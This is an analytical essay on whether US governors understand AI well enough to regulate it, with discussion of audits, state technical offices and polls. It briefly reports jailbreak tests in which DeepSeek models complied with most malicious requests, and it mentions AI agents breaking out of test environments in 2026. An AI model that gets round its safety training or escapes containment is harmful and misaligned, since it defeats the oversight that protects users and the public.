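A day after the governors published their principles, Townhall, a conservative news site, ran an article by Jeff Charles. Its headline says the governors admit that they don't understand AI and are "demanding a say in regulating it anyway".

The evidence is a social media post, reproduced by Charles, in which Ahmad Shah Mohibi wrote that the four governors "do not think government understands AI well enough to regulate it". He was apparently describing their joint appearance on the television programme Bloomberg This Weekend, but the post includes neither the question nor anyone's answer. A governor who said no when asked whether government understands AI well enough could have meant that nobody should regulate it, or that officials need outside help to do so. The second meaning fits better with principles that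 call for independent reviews.

Mohibi drew a milder conclusion than Charles. He thought the principles could be a useful starting point, but that their success would depend entirely on turning broad ideas into rules that keep pace with the technology.

### The argument in three steps

Most of Charles's article is ordinary news reporting, so a reader has to work out the argument from the headline. It seems to go like this:

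1. Governors admit that they do not understand AI.
2. Nobody should regulate what they do not understand.
3. So governors should have no say in regulating AI.

The first step of the objection narrows the remark Mohibi reported, which was about government in general and so covers Congress and the federal agencies too. If the argument works, it also defeats the Great American AI Act and preemption. A member of Congress who votes to block state AI laws is judging which rules the country can do without, and needs to understand AI to judge well.

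At least one governor has admitted that she doesn't know much about AI. The National Governors Association's *Governors Leading on Artificial Intelligence* quotes Kay Ivey, the Republican governor of Alabama, as saying she would not "preach like I know a lick about AI". She then promised that Alabama would make sure people use AI properly. Presumably she expected to rely on people who knew more, and so saw no contradiction.

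Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, writes that the technology is developing so fast that even the people building it don't understand it, let alone lawmakers. Developers know much more than legislators about how to train a model and what it can do. But they often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and they have repeatedly failed to predict what their agents would do in tests. If a lack of full understanding disqualifies governors from regulating AI, it is also a reason to doubt that companies can regulate themselves.

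The second step is easier to defend as the claim that people who understand less should defer to people who understand more. That version supports much of the governors' proposal, which leaves the most technical subject, the risks of developing advanced models, mainly to Washington.

### How much a regulator needs to know

Agencies often regulate products without knowing how they work. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a medicine whose mechanism nobody has fully explained, if trials show it is safe and effective. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades on that basis.

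A state could treat chatbots in much the same way. Suppose its testers hold 1,000 conversations with a companion chatbot while posing as 13-year-olds, and the chatbot gives sexual replies in 40 of them. The rate is 4 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. To measure it, the testers need a clear definition of a sexual reply, a realistic set of conversations and some statistics, but no knowledge of the model's weights.

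The comparison with medicine is limited because a company can change its chatbot every few weeks, while a pill stays the same after approval. The state would have to repeat the test after each major update. This adds work, but the test is inexpensive and much of it can run automatically.

Other rules demand far more knowledge, as these examples show:

| Rule | What officials need to know |
|---|---|
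| A chatbot must tell children that it is not human | Whether the notice appears |
| A hiring tool must not reject women at a much higher rate than men without good reason | Applicants' results, some statistics, and what the job requires |
| A developer must report serious incidents within 72 hours | Which incidents are serious enough to matter |
| A developer may not train a model above a set level of capability | How to measure capability, and at what level it becomes dangerous |

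The objection is weak against the first rule but strong against the last. Governor Cox draws roughly the same line when he distinguishes developing AI from selling sexualised chatbots to children. According to Cabrera in *‘States must act’*, he also put this distinction to technology executives at a summit in Utah.

Even rules on use can go wrong when lawmakers misjudge the technology. Colorado's discarded law on algorithmic discrimination is the best evidence for Charles's side, and the California chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed may be another example. In both cases state officials recognised the problem before the law did much damage, though in Colorado it took them two years.

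### Borrowing knowledge from outsiders

Governors aren't expected to test AI models themselves, just as they aren't expected to do the engineering behind bridge safety standards. Under their proposal, independent reviewers would examine a developer's models or procedures and give officials their findings. The governors' own staff also seek outside advice. The National Governors Association planned for its working group on AI and employment to meet every two months and hear from national experts.

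Relying on outside experts has two drawbacks. First, the experts may have interests of their own. The working group's partners include McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI and therefore has some reason to be optimistic about it. Second, officials need some knowledge themselves to use experts well. Suppose two firms offer to review a model, one for $300,000 and the other for $3 million. Unless someone in the attorney general's office can tell whether the cheaper firm has left out tests that matter, the state will probably choose on price.

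So reviews let a government work with fewer experts, but it still needs some. A small team that can read an audit critically and ask for missing tests may be enough for most of what the governors want states to do.

### Technical staff in Washington and the states

The main federal body with this kind of expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Few state agencies today could run tests like those it published that September on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

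But the security reviews in President Trump's June order are voluntary, the Star-Telegram reports, so the center can access American companies' unreleased models only if those companies consent. Illinois, by contrast, will soon have the legal power to require an audit, but much less ability than the center to judge the result. The two governments would do better together, for instance if federal testers helped Illinois interpret the audits.

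States have been building some capacity. By April 2025 governors had appointed AI leads and set up task forces, according to the National Governors Association's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence*, and that month the association briefed governors' lawyers on the subject. In the association's November press release, Governor Braun said states were moving quickly to make their governments "AI-ready", which suggests that they are not ready yet, as does NASCIO's finding that many new AI officials lack staff, money and authority.

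Utah is further along than most states in learning about AI. In 2024 it set up an Office of AI Policy, which Utah Policy's *America needs AI that is pro-human* describes as the first of its kind in the country. Companies can test AI tools there under real conditions while the state measures the results. The office studied mental health chatbots before Utah passed its law on them in 2025, so legislators had better evidence than news stories. This is a good model for other states because it produces knowledge about how people use AI, which is what the governors want states to regulate.

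Such an office would not be expensive for a state to copy. Ten technical staff at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, or 0.004 percent of a $50 billion state budget. Hiring them would be harder than funding them, since AI companies can pay good researchers several times as much. Small states could share an office, and the NGA would be an obvious organisation to set one up.

Cox argues that states also have a different kind of competence because they are closer to their communities and can respond faster than Washington, according to Digital Watch's *Utah governor urges state control over AI rules*. He wanted states to lead and federal agencies to support them, which goes further than the principles he endorsed in November. States have certainly been faster. Speed and local contact help officials notice that children are getting hurt, but they don't help anyone decide whether a frontier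 model is safe to release.

Congress has often used superior federal expertise as a reason to override states. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts it among the three main goals of past preemption on new technologies, especially where national security was involved. But when Congress has displaced state law, it has usually put a federal rule in its place. Expertise is a reason to prefer a well-informed federal rule to a poorly informed state one, not a reason to have no rule.

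### Whether to wait until government knows more

A defender of Charles could reply that governors could learn first and regulate later. Moore thinks they have already waited too long. *Wes Moore links Washington's AI inaction to corruption and dark money* (Curi, 2026) reports his complaint that government is protecting people from a fast-moving technology "at a snail's pace".

The experts who advised California were more careful. In a draft quoted by MultiState, they say they are uncertain whether the people who speculate about the most extreme risks are right, but that if they are, the cost of inaction is "extremely high". This argument for acting under uncertainty works only if acting early does more good than harm.

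In a hypothetical example, a good rule prevents $150 million more harm each year than it costs, and a bad rule does $100 million more harm than good each year. A legislature that acts now has a 60 percent chance of writing a good rule. If it studies the subject for a year first, the chance rises to 80 percent. The expected benefit is $50 million a year from a rule written now and $100 million a year from a rule written next year.

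| Choice | Expected benefit over five years |
|---|---|
| Act now and never revise the rule | $250 million |
| Wait a year, then act | $400 million |
| Act now and rewrite the rule after a year | $450 million |

Waiting is better than acting now only if the legislature cannot correct its mistakes. Charles therefore has a stronger case against rules that are hard to undo, and the governors have a stronger case if they carry out the regular reviews they promise. The example leaves out catastrophes, which favour acting early because a legislature can repeal a bad law but cannot reverse a disaster. It also assumes that a year of study makes legislators better informed, but AI may change so much in that year that they understand it no better.

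Some rules also give government knowledge it lacks. If developers have to report serious incidents, officials learn what goes wrong, how often, and at which companies. A governor who says that government does not understand AI has a good reason to ask for these reports before anything more ambitious. The governors' proposal includes such a reporting requirement.

### Other critics of the governors

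Little other criticism specifically of the November principles seems to have appeared in the two weeks after their publication. The principles may have been too broad to give opponents much to attack, and the companies and the White House may have been more concerned with the bills in Congress.

When the White House asked Congress in March to preempt state AI laws, the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the plan, while lawmakers in states with leading AI laws criticised it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Safety groups have mostly sided with the states on preemption.

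The closest think tank argument to Charles's is in R Street's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, an older article that accuses California and New York of regulating frontier models over "amorphous safety concerns". If legislators cannot say what harm they expect, they will have trouble writing a rule that prevents it. This complaint was fairer in 2025 than it is now, because the agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 gave legislators a specific problem, although the largest feared harms remain speculative.

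### Whom Americans trust to regulate AI

Polls show whether the public would accept governors in this role, though the results depend a great deal on the question asked. They can't establish who is competent, because most respondents know less about AI than the officials they are judging.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) whether the federal government or state governments "should take the lead on regulating" AI. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2026) reports a survey that instead asked how much responsibility each should have. A late 2025 Fox News poll asked voters who should oversee AI and listed Congress and the president separately. Navigator Research let people choose the three bodies they trusted most in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

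| Poll | Respondents and date | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Voters, late 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults, 17 February to 20 March 2026 | Federal or state governments to take the lead | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| Balara | 1,002 registered voters, 15–18 May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility | Tech industry 54%, federal 51%, states 39% |
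| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | Choose the three most trusted to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, international body 21% |

States do worst in polls when people have to choose one leader. In the Annenberg poll, Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to favor state leadership, at 15 percent each, despite their party's traditional support for states' rights. States do much better when the question allows shared responsibility. In the late 2025 poll, they were about level with Congress, partly because the federal vote was split between Congress and the president, who together had 35 percent.

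These results are a bigger problem for a governor who wants states to lead on AI generally than for the November proposal, which gives Washington the lead on national risks. None of the four questions distinguished developing advanced models from using them. A pollster could test the proposal's division of responsibility by asking who should decide whether a new model is safe to release and who should set rules for chatbots that children use. Many people might well answer the two questions differently.

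Confidence in the federal government is not high either. A Reuters/Ipsos poll described in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters think the Trump administration and Congress do not take the risks of AI seriously enough. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. This is probably because a Republican is now president, in which case the answers reflect trust in the president as much as views on technical skill.

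The public shares some of Charles's doubts about government, since the most popular regulators in the October poll were experts from outside both government and the industry. But 66 percent of respondents to the same poll still wanted more regulation of AI, and only 12 percent wanted less. Among Republicans, 61 percent wanted more. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports a similar result from the University of Southern California, along with distrust of large technology companies in both parties.

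Independent checks are even more popular. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, also reported by the Star-Telegram, 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats backed a formal government review of models. The institute campaigns for AI safety, which is a reason for some caution about its figures, but they are consistent with the other results. The governors' request for independent reviews is probably closer to what the public wants than any claim that governors should be in charge.
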